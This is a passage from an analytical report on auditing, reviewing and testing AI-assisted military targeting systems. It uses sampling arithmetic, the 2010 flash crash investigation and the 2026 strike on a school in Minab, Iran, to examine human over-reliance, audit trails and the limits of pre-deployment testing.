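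Arithmetic explains part of the disagreement. The number of wrong recommendations that pass review equals the total number of recommendations, times the system's error rate, times the share of errors that reviewers miss. The table shows this number for 1,000 recommendations.

| System's error rate | Reviewers catch none | Reviewers catch half | Reviewers catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 10 |
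| 5% | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 1 |

A system that is wrong 1% of the time and gets no useful review lets through as many errors as one that is wrong 10% of the time and has reviewers who catch 90% of its errors. This supports Santoro, since hurried reviewers with one screen are unlikely to catch that many. Review could still halve the errors of a good system, but only if people stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier literature review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so human review may be weaker for better software.

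Control by design also gives outsiders more to examine. If the important choices lie in thresholds and training data, someone independent has to see them. Santoro himself says that trust requires "demonstrable evidence" of the right trade-offs. Anyone monitoring for drift would have to learn which past recommendations were wrong. Gaube and colleagues want both kinds of control, with some overseers correcting individual outputs as they appear and others looking for patterns across many cases.

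### Measuring the quality of review

An approval log proves only that someone pressed a button to approve a recommendation. In November 2026, Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* reported that Pentagon investigators had named excessive reliance on Maven, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery, among the things that went wrong in the war on Iran. An approval log could not confirm or refute the finding about excessive reliance, so an auditor would have to measure how people reviewed Maven's recommendations.

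Asking operators how they use an AI system is not enough, because they may defer to it more than they say. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical military decisions, participants often said that they distrusted a computer's moral judgement, and none reported following the robot blindly. Holbrook and colleagues, however, observed that most participants gave way when a robot disagreed with them. Drawing on 14 expert interviews, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Signals in the Noise* that operators review an AI system less critically as it proves useful and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate.

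Review time is the easiest thing to measure, but the auditor should look at the spread of times for each kind of target as well as the average. Twenty seconds may be enough for a missile launcher that the same analyst has tracked for an hour, but not for a house. A reviewer can also leave a window open without reading it, so the audit trail should also record whether the reviewer opened the underlying imagery or consulted a source outside the system.

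The refusal rate limits the share of errors that reviewers can have caught. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers refuse 0.5% of its recommendations, they have caught at most a tenth of the errors, even if every refusal was justified. A high rate is harder to interpret, because reviewers may be rejecting good recommendations, as the crew of the Vincennes did. The auditor needs ground truth to tell whether the refusals were justified. The auditor also needs to know what happened after them, because reviewers were not really free to refuse if another officer routinely approved the same target an hour later, or if those who refused often soon lost the job.

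Planted errors test reviewers more directly. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations secretly insert mistakes into an AI system's advice and see whether users reject them, much as companies send staff fake scam emails. The mistakes must be serious enough to matter but not too obvious. Hunter and colleagues call people over-reliant only if they follow the machine on a problem they would have solved better alone, so the test needs a baseline for how well people do without the advice. In the aircraft experiments, researchers recorded each person's answer before showing the advice, and an auditor could do the same with a sample of targets.

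In a live targeting system, a planted error could kill someone. Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills in nuclear command and control and would use a dedicated training environment instead. The same caution should apply to approving strikes, although reviewers who know they are in an exercise may check more carefully than usual. An auditor could reduce that problem by replaying old recommendations on workstations with no link to weapons and mixing in planted errors, without telling reviewers how many errors there are or where they appear. The auditor should choose the errors, because a command that sets its own test can make it easy.

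The drill also has to be large. A unit that catches all of 20 randomly chosen planted errors could still be missing up to about 14% of errors of that kind, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 1%, it would have to catch all of about 300 planted errors.

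## Assessing decisions after they have been made

The arithmetic for planted errors also applies to real decisions. To use it, an outside body needs a complete list of past decisions, a random sample from that list, and enough evidence to tell which sampled decisions were wrong.

### How many decisions to examine

Suppose a share p of a system's decisions is wrong. One decision picked at random is right with probability 1 − p, and n decisions picked at random are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is therefore:

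1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong decision. If 0.1% are wrong, the auditor needs about 3,000 cases for the same chance. The table also shows the labour required at 30 minutes and at a full working day per case. The longer time may be more realistic when reviewers have to look for evidence outside the file.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases needed for a 95% chance of at least one error | Hours at 30 minutes each | Hours at 8 hours each |
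|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 15 | 232 |
| 1% | about 300 | 150 | 2,400 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 1,500 | 24,000 |

An auditor learns about as much from a sample of 300 decisions out of 500,000 as from 300 out of 5,000, because the total hardly matters when it is much larger than the sample. A system that becomes ten times faster therefore doesn't need ten times as many auditors. US forces struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of their campaign against Iran. Re-examining all of them at 30 minutes each would take 6,500 hours, but four people could re-examine a sample of 300 in a week.

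A single error proves that the system makes errors but is weak evidence of how often. An auditor who found three in a sample of 300 would estimate the rate at 1%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Finding none would suggest a rate below about 1%, which at 1,000 targets a day could still mean nearly ten wrong ones. These estimates assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, they would need to find no errors in about 600 cases, instead of 300, to support the same 1% limit.

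Random sampling works well for measuring error rates but is unlikely to find a particular disaster. If one target among 13,000 was a school, a random sample of 300 would include it only 2.3% of the time, and even a sample of 3,000 would miss it three times out of four. Auditors therefore also need to select some cases deliberately, such as strikes near schools, strikes based on old imagery, approvals that took a few seconds, and every strike alleged to have killed civilians. These cases are riskier than average, so auditors should leave them out of the estimated error rate.

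The list of decisions can also be misleading. If it contains only strikes, the auditor cannot see the recommendations that operators refused. Threats the system never flagged are not on any list, so the auditor can find them only by searching the raw imagery again.

Auditors must also decide what counts as an error. An operator may attack a building on good evidence and still be mistaken about what it was. Auditors should record separately whether the target was what the operator believed it to be and whether the operator did enough to find out. Someone who already knows that a strike killed children may judge the operator's care too harshly, so auditors should see the file as it stood before the strike and learn the outcome only after they have judged that care.

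### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Financial regulators have already had to reconstruct events that ended before anyone understood them. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes that afternoon. Two agencies investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

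CFTC and SEC staff released preliminary findings on the flash crash of 6 May 2010 after 12 days, on 18 May, and full findings after 147 days, on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). ThinkAdvisor's *Schapiro Kanjorski comment on flash crash report* (2010) quotes Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, describing staff "scouring the data, interviewing market participants and reconstructing the events of May 6".

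Although the regulators were thousands of times slower than the market, they could work out what had happened because exchanges and brokers had kept records of their orders and trades. This took months, partly because the records were scattered.

In 2012 the SEC adopted a rule requiring the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of quotes and trades in US stocks and options. The trail is still running, but on 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take it over from the 29 exchanges and associations that jointly own it, according to The National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The SEC had concluded that dividing control among so many owners made the trail difficult to run, though it still considers the trail necessary.

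The system's running costs had also reached nearly $250 million a year before recent changes cut them by more than $100 million, and a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's arrangement for funding it. Under the proposal, Congress would fund it. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). In August, Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* reported that any change would come in late 2027 at the earliest.

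Some of the trail's more routine rules would matter just as much for a targeting system. Firms must synchronise their clocks, for example. If the clocks of two military computers differed by five seconds, an investigator might not be able to tell whether an officer approved a strike before or after a new image arrived. The proposed rule would also require firms to correct faulty data they have already reported and to keep their records for at least three years.

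Three years would be too short a time to keep records on targets. A building can stay on a target list for a decade, and the error behind a mistaken strike may date from the year someone added it. An armed force would have to keep the history of each entry for as long as the entry remains in use, and for some years after any strike.

The comparison with finance has limits. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so a regulator can check one party's record against the other's. An attacker's inspector general gets no matching record from the people a missile hits. Trading records also include the share price, whereas a strike log may show exactly where a missile landed without showing who was inside the building. The crash is strong evidence that people working slowly can reconstruct fast events, but much weaker evidence that they can find out whether a target was the right one.

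### What an audit trail must hold

An audit trail is the stored record that lets someone reconstruct a decision. For one recommended target, it would need to include at least the following.

| Contents of the record | What a reviewer can establish from it |
|---|---|
| Version of the software and each model, with settings and thresholds | Which system made the recommendation, and whether forces still use it |
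| Inputs, with the source and age of each | Whether the evidence was current, and whether two sources had the same origin |
| Output, including any score, rank or warning | What the system recommended, and how strongly |
| What the operator saw and opened | Whether the operator had a fair chance of noticing a mistake |
| What the operator did, with any reasons | Whether anyone assessed, changed or refused the recommendation |
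| Time of each step, from synchronised clocks | The order of events, and how long people spent on them |
| Result of the strike and later reports of harm | Whether the target was what the operator took it for |

The recorded age of an input can easily be wrong. If software copies a database entry about a building between systems, the copy may carry yesterday's date even though nobody has looked at the building for eight years. The useful date is when someone last checked the entry against the building itself.

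Records should include the system's output as well as the model and its inputs. Some models, including many language models, can give different answers to the same question, so running the old version again may not reproduce what the operator received. The records should also show what the operator saw, because a warning may have appeared only two menus away from the approval button.

Linking records from separate systems is harder than storing them. Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle, because the records of 13,000 targets would fit on one large hard drive even if each target needed a gigabyte, mostly for imagery. But an investigator may have the full log of the targeting software and still lack an analyst's comment in another program, which appears to be what went wrong at Minab.

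### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The fullest account of how this happened is a Bloomberg investigation, carried in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on anonymous officials, some of them directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

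The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. The building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images indicate that by 2017 walls divided the two and they had separate entrances, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a public website. But US records still listed the site as a Guard facility.

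At least one American analyst had noticed the change. Bloomberg's sources said that the analyst detected modifications as early as 2019 and recorded remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* cites a US official who said that an analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years earlier, but that other staffs and agencies had not heard of it. A remark that the building had changed would have been a reason to look again, while a remark that it was a school should have taken it off the target list. Without the text of the remarks, it is hard to judge how serious the failure to pass them on was.

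Before the war, the administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven, still with its old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing such lists, and Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

By then, CENTCOM had largely removed one possible check by cutting its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about Minab. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre from 2024, told the Associated Press that staff there knew the list of protected sites was out of date, and that cuts had stopped work to update it.

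That Saturday was a school day. When news arrived that bombs were falling on Tehran, teachers began calling parents to come and collect their children. Some parents had come and gone before the explosions. According to Bloomberg, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds. The Associated Press could not confirm how many weapons hit the school itself, but found damage to at least five buildings in the compound.

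### The dispute over AI's part

Officials from the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff had relied too much on Maven's AI and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault.

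Both accounts could be true. Maven may have processed a wrong entry exactly as its developers intended, while people later in the process assumed that any entry in Maven had already been checked. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. If so, the fault lay in a mismatch between what the software did and what its users believed it did, which testing the software alone would not have revealed.

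After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. The addition suggests that such a check was technically possible before the war, but it doesn't prove that the earlier software malfunctioned.

It is also uncertain whether the school would have survived without AI. The wrong entry existed before anyone loaded it into Maven, and an older, slower process would have started from the same database. People had spent some of the hours that Maven saved on matching targets to the operation's aims, which would not necessarily have led anyone to look at the building. But a person who spends an hour with a file has more chances to notice a football pitch. An audit trail of the kind described above could narrow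 the dispute considerably, because it would show whether Maven displayed the age of the entry and whether anyone opened a recent image.

Much of the failure at Minab developed over years. The entry had been wrong for about nine years, and the analyst's remarks had been on file for about seven. During that time, an outside body with no ability to intervene in a strike could have sampled the target database and compared each sampled entry with a current satellite image. If 1% of the entries were out of date, checking 300 would very probably have found at least one. It might not have been the Minab entry, but it would have given the command a reason to check the rest.

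### An investigation without a published result

Within hours of the attack, some Pentagon personnel knew that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources. Less than a week later, two US officials said that military investigators thought US responsibility was likely but had not reached a final conclusion (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). By 11 March, there was a preliminary finding of a "targeting error", according to *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026).

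CENTCOM then appointed a general from outside the command to lead a formal investigation. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported Hegseth's promise that "we'll share it when we have it". In July, the Associated Press reported that much of the work was complete and that CENTCOM, which had commissioned the investigation, was reviewing the findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report from the same month that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike. President Trump meanwhile told reporters, "I don't think it was us."

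Others reached conclusions first, including a United Nations fact-finding mission, which in September found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The mission applied the duty of verification that Sari examines.

In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The investigation was officially still under way. A House defence bill would give the department 30 days after the investigation's completion to send the report to the armed services committee, but the department could postpone that deadline by not declaring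 the investigation complete. The Senate's draft also seeks the report's release.

In November, Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, read out articles of impeachment against Hegseth that cite the strike, according to Tehran Times' *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war*. On 22 November, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not named its causes, according to *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), in which the Russian regional news site 72news.ru summarized reporting by The Atlantic.

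The speed of the targeting can explain little of this delay. The Pentagon had a preliminary finding in under two weeks, about as long as the regulators took to produce their first account of the crash, and the full inquiry was nearly finished by the summer. The public is still waiting because the institution under investigation decides when to publish. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and described what had happened in less than a month.

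### How many people died

Sources differ even on how many people died in the airstrike on the Iranian school. Iran cut off the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out, and the explosions left many bodies unrecognizable. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, spent months identifying victims from public material. Drop Site News, a US investigative outlet, produced a count by interviewing teachers, parents and first responders. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) reported that count in October.

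| Who gave the figure | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, in early March, via Stewart and Ali | 150 | 150 students |
| Iranian state media, via the Associated Press | 168 | Not given |
| Iranian officials in March, via Fox News | 168 to 180 | Mostly girls aged 7 to 12 |
| Turse, in March | At least 175 | Not given |
| Airwars, via the Associated Press | 157 to 168 | 123 |
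| Bloomberg, via the Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Drop Site News, via WBOI | At least 156 | 120 |

The Airwars figure has the best support, because the group identified 157 people by name. Its upper limit allows for victims the group could not identify. The Iranian total of 168 is at the top of that range and may be right, but the government also used the number as a slogan, on the national football team's badges and in the name of its negotiating team. The figures above 168 date from the first weeks.

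### Harm before the findings arrive

More wrong strikes may occur while investigators are still reviewing earlier ones. If a system contributed to 342 strikes a day, the American average in the first 38 days, and 1% of them hit the wrong target, there would be about 41 wrong strikes by day 12, when the financial regulators had a preliminary account of the crash they were investigating. There would be about 500 by day 147, when they had a full account. A 38-day campaign would end, after about 130 wrong strikes, long before the full report.

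Reviewing a decision after it has been made protects people mainly by changing later decisions, so its value depends on how soon the first usable findings reach someone who can act on them. At Minab, knowing that an outdated record had led to a missile strike on a school was enough to justify checking similar targets that same week. Investigators did not need to reconstruct the whole sequence of events before warning that other records might be just as old.

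Expecting a later review may also make operators more careful, as it does accountants. But this effect is likely to be weak if operators think the findings will stay secret.

### Errors that nobody records

Minab attracted attention because the victims were children, many people died and video spread quickly. If a missile killed one family in a house wrongly listed as a command post, the only record might be a log entry for a successful strike. A reviewer who later drew that entry in a random sample would find a complete log and no sign of a mistake, because the log would not show what was actually in the building.

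Suppose 1% of strikes hit the wrong target, but someone collects evidence of the mistake in only one case out of ten. Reviewers who sample strikes and depend on that evidence would see an error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. They would need to review about 3,000 strikes to have a 95% chance of finding even one error.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) documented that the US department let part of its capacity to collect such evidence lapse. Its evaluation, published on 13 May, covers the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022, which set 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four, but it had not fully met any by the deadline.

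That last result is less bad than it sounds, because many of the actions applied to every combatant command or every military service, and the department could not count such an action as complete until all of them had finished. Some of the delay had ordinary bureaucratic causes. Fifteen parts of the department reported difficulty hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not assign the offices responsible for the actions until December 2024, more than two years into the plan.

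Events after February 2025 are more worrying. The acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed major changes to the programme. Hegseth had not announced a decision on them by April 2026, but parts of the department stopped work anyway. They ended funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm, which had been on track for first use on 1 October 2025. The steering committee stopped meeting, and many specialist staff left or moved to other jobs. An official at one combatant command said the command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025.

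The inspector general concluded that the department may not comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy did not agree that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance.

The evaluation covered a civilian harm programme, and its stated objective did not include AI. It establishes that the department stopped funding a central platform for information on civilian harm a few months before a campaign that struck some 13,000 targets. It does not show that any particular wrong strike escaped notice, and the platform might have worked badly. But an auditor checking a sample of those targets would now have to gather more of the evidence from scattered command files, satellite images and outside groups. Airwars needed months to identify the victims of one strike, so an auditor could hardly repeat that work for 300 strikes.

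The evaluation also illustrates a strength of slow oversight. The inspectors examined years of decisions by many offices and noticed a reversal that they could not have seen in any single strike log.

### Findings about a version no longer in use

Maven gained its new check for outdated intelligence after Minab. If an investigator now concluded that Maven did not look for outdated entries, the finding would describe an earlier version, and Palantir could fairly answer that it had already added a check. Outsiders could not tell from the Minab case whether that check works.

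Smaller, more frequent samples would help. If a developer replaced its model every three months, each version would produce about 31,000 cases at 342 a day. Each version would need its own sample, because one version's error rate may not hold for the next. Reviewing four samples of 300 cases a year would take 600 hours at 30 minutes per case, which is less than one person's full-time work. Even at eight hours per case, a team of five or six could do it. The difficulty would be getting reliable evidence about the targets before the next version arrived.

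Some findings remain useful through many model updates, because updating the model does not connect two databases, restore a civilian-harm team or correct users' mistaken beliefs about what the software checks. Reviewers should therefore separate faults in the model from faults in the data and in how staff use the system. At Minab, the published evidence points more strongly to the data and the staff's expectations than to the model.

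An auditor who has kept the inputs and established the truth about several hundred targets can also use those cases to test the developer's next version. Palantir's new function, for instance, could be given the Minab file as it stood on 27 February, without the later news about the school. The auditor should keep some cases secret, because a developer who knows them all could adjust the software to pass. Even a perfect result would cover only the kinds of mistakes that someone had already found.

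## What testing before use can show

A review cannot help people already killed in a strike, so armed forces also test systems before using them. How much a test can establish depends on the claim testers want to check.

A claim that a system is sound has four parts: function, error limit, conditions of use and lawfulness. A certificate for an imaginary detector might state that:

- the software finds mobile missile launchers in satellite images;
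- it misses at most 10% of them, and at most 5% of its labels are wrong;
- these figures hold for daytime images of open desert taken within the past day;
- forces may lawfully use it to suggest targets that a person then verifies.

Nobody could properly check the certificate if it left out any of these parts. If it stated only that the software "supports targeting", there would be no basis for judging whether the software had labelled a bus correctly. Without an error limit, no number of mistakes would contradict the certificate. Without conditions of use, the developer could blame any failure on unusual weather, or use results from the desert as evidence of how the system would perform in a city. Without a statement on lawfulness, a lawyer would have no claim to examine, and a system could score perfectly at a task that forces may not lawfully carry out, such as marking every adult man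 in a district as a fighter.

Soundness is broader than reliability. Blanchard and Bruun, following an international standard, define reliability as functioning as intended for a given time in a given environment. A reliable system may still be unlawful, and lawfulness is the hardest part of soundness to test. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that comparison depends on the particular attack. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, write that developers rarely build safeguards for this judgement into their systems, and that doing so is arguably impossible.

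### Official approval before use

The most important official checks before use are the legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I and the US Department of Defense's senior review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09.

| | Article 36 review | Senior review under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The state that wants the weapon, through officials it chooses | Three senior defence officials, before development and again before fielding |
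| What they examine | Whether international law would prohibit use of the weapon in some or all circumstances | Design, human control, testing, training and legality |
| Decision-support systems | Disputed | Outside the directive if they are not weapon systems |
| Text in force | The 1977 protocol | Probably the version of 25 January 2023; an update was due by 3 September 2026 |

Article 36 requires a state to review its own weapons but does not require it to publish the result. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Assaad and Dorsey argue that customary law requires even states outside the protocol to carry out such reviews.

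The article covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", which clearly includes autonomous weapons but less certainly includes decision-support systems. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the International Committee of the Red Cross counts software built into a weapons platform as a means, and software that influences how forces use weapons as a method. On that reading, Maven would need a review, but states have not settled whether the article covers such systems.

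A review can also approve a system that the military later misuses. Assaad and Dorsey think that Israel's Lavender and Habsora could in principle have met the formal criteria of Article 36, and that the problem was how the military used them. A lawyer might reasonably approve a database on the understanding that analysts will examine every name. That approval would give little assurance if analysts spent only twenty seconds on each name, as Israeli officers alleged. A system's function can change too. Operators experimented with Maven's video-analysis software until it became a targeting tool, and a legal opinion on the original software would not cover that use.

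The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires "rigorous" verification and realistic testing that give "sufficient confidence" in a weapon. It doesn't define "sufficient" numerically, so each programme has to set its own error limit. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in senior reviews before development and before fielding. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 original, describes the 2023 version as the directive's first major update.

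Many weapons are exempt from review by these officials. DefenseScoop (2023) lists several exemptions, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Phalanx seems to belong in that group. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected are also exempt, so adding an approval button could take a system out of senior review even if operators rarely refuse. Whether a weapon is reviewed therefore depends largely on how it is classified, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

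The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review when military need is urgent, according to Breaking Defense (2023). A spokesperson told the outlet in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or the department had waived the review for those that did. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that an official declined in January 2023 to tell civil-society groups whether any system had gone through the process. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the review had ever stopped a weapon.

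The rules may soon change. President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, of 5 June 2026, required the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The 2023 version was still current when he signed the memorandum, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No replacement appears to have been made public since.

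The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new text refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If that changes, any approval based on a person starting each action will no longer apply.

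### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial. As with samples of past decisions, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, testers look for the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the solution is:

p ≈ 3/n

Running n trials without a failure therefore supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The last column of the table applies each limit to the 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign, as if a system had made one decision about each target.

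| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Failures among 13,000 targets at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 130 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 13 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

Testing a claim of 99% reliability takes relatively few trials. Supporting a limit of one failure in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, or more than eight years of testing at ten live trials a day. If the system failed once, testers would need about 47,000 trials to support the same limit.

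Trials must be independent of each other and representative of actual use. Thirty thousand images from 100 drone flights may provide little more evidence than 100 trials if the weather, camera and terrain barely change within a flight. Even with no failures, 100 trials cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 3%.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered systems such as aircraft controls, where the target may be one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate this. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand.

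Butler and Finelli also argued that combining several separately written programs would not avoid the problem. Two programs that each fail once in 100 trials would fail together only once in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but showing that they are independent would take an impractical amount of testing. Two image-recognition models trained on the same pictures could easily fail on the same images.

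Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) what someone with no strong prior expectation should believe about a system that has run without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, that person should put the chance of another 1,000 at about one half, and the chance of another 10,000 at about one in eleven.

Few targeting systems need a standard close to aviation's, but the same reasoning limits what testers can promise about rare, disastrous errors, such as mistaking a school for a barracks once in several thousand cases.

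### Whether other evidence can replace trials

Simulation can add to the evidence from live trials, because it produces millions of cases cheaply and can include events too dangerous to stage. But if 1% of real situations contain something the simulator's programmers left out, and nobody knows how the system would behave in them, the true failure rate could be 1% even after a million clean runs. That is no better than the limit from 300 representative trials. Assaad and Dorsey doubt that any simulation can fully reproduce a battlefield, where terrain and population vary and civilians come and go.

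Prior evidence can help when a new version differs little from one with a long record. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this in principle but pointed out that an assessor can reach a very strong conclusion from a short test only by starting with a belief that is nearly as strong. Something has to justify that belief. Decades of service might justify it for part of Phalanx, but a language model released last month has no such record.

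Design analysis is probably the most useful of these alternatives for preventing a particular kind of disaster. Engineers can inspect a short piece of code that stops a weapon from firing outside a marked area, and may be able to prove that it works for every possible input, but the proof would not cover a mistake in the map. A block on striking protected sites would not have protected the school in Minab if the list of sites was as outdated as the target database. No one can yet prove that a neural network will recognise every school it is shown.

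These methods can justify fewer trials for some claims. Testers who rely on them should state their assumptions so that others can check whether the simulator, earlier record or proof applies to the system in use.

### Why machine learning makes testing harder

The 3/n rule holds only if a system fails as often in use as it did in testing, and an enemy has good reason to make it fail more often. Suppose a detector mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher when the lorry's roof carries a certain pattern, and this happens in one out of 10,000 randomly chosen images. Once the enemy discovers this, it can paint the pattern on every lorry. Directive 3000.09 requires developers to consider adversaries who adapt, but testers can try only the tricks they think of.

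The test set may also differ from the battlefield even if the enemy does nothing to cause the difference. A change in how common the targets are can be enough to alter the results greatly. The table shows a detector that finds 90% of missile launchers and mislabels 1% of other vehicles as launchers.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share of labels that are wrong |
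|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 500 | 500 | 450 | 5 | 1% |
| Battlefield | 10 | 9,990 | 9 | 100 | 92% |

The detector distinguishes vehicles equally well in both rows. The developer could truthfully report that 99% of its labels were correct in testing, even if analysts in the field found that eleven of every twelve were wrong. A certificate therefore has to include the denominator of its error rate and how common the targets were in the test.

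Each update also calls for new tests, because retraining can change how a model treats any input, including those it used to handle correctly. A developer who issued four versions a year and wanted to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each would need 30,000 clean trials per version, or 120,000 a year. To finish 30,000 within Hegseth's 30-day target for deploying new models, testers would have to complete 1,000 a day. A computer could process that many stored images quickly, but people would first have to find suitable images and establish what is in them.

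Testers can rerun an old test set after every update, and Directive 3000.09 requires retesting after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. Rerunning the old set is an easy way to find out whether a model has lost an ability, but it will not reveal a new fault in a situation the set never covered. Assaad and Dorsey conclude that one legal review before deployment is not enough for a model that changes, and suggest continuous or repeated reviews. Someone then has to decide which changes are large enough to require a new review.

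### The US software pathway

American buying rules leave that decision largely to individual programmes, according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026). Lugo and Davis studied the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Defense Department's main procedure for acquiring software. Records of real programmes are hard to obtain, so they invented two, one for a tool that combined images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets and one for conventional software that planned fuel-efficient flights. They followed both through the planning phase and judged whether official documents gave the programme team explicit, partial or no guidance.

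For the targeting tool, Lugo and Davis rated the guidance on testing as explicit, although much of the detail about AI is in supplementary documents that a team might overlook. They rated the guidance on data, cybersecurity and traceability, management after fielding, and human oversight as partial. The rules require monitoring after fielding but set no standard threshold for detecting drift or for retraining and reauthorising a model. They warn that teams may treat a major change to a model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs.

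The department's policies on responsible AI call for accountability and a way to disengage a system. But under the pathway's core instruction, a programme can move from planning to development without a fixed check that meaningful human oversight is technically possible. A team could complete the required plans and start building a targeting system without showing that operators will be able to override it. The same rules worked reasonably well for the flight planner, because its users can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather.

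These ratings are one analyst's judgements about documents, informed by experience in defence buying, and programme teams may add checks that the rules do not require. The documents date from November 2025 or earlier. A newer instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That should make some faults easier to trace. But the instruction's AI provisions mainly cover using AI to write code, so it does not clearly fill the gaps that Lugo and Davis found in the rules for a targeting model.

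### The same limits for independent testers

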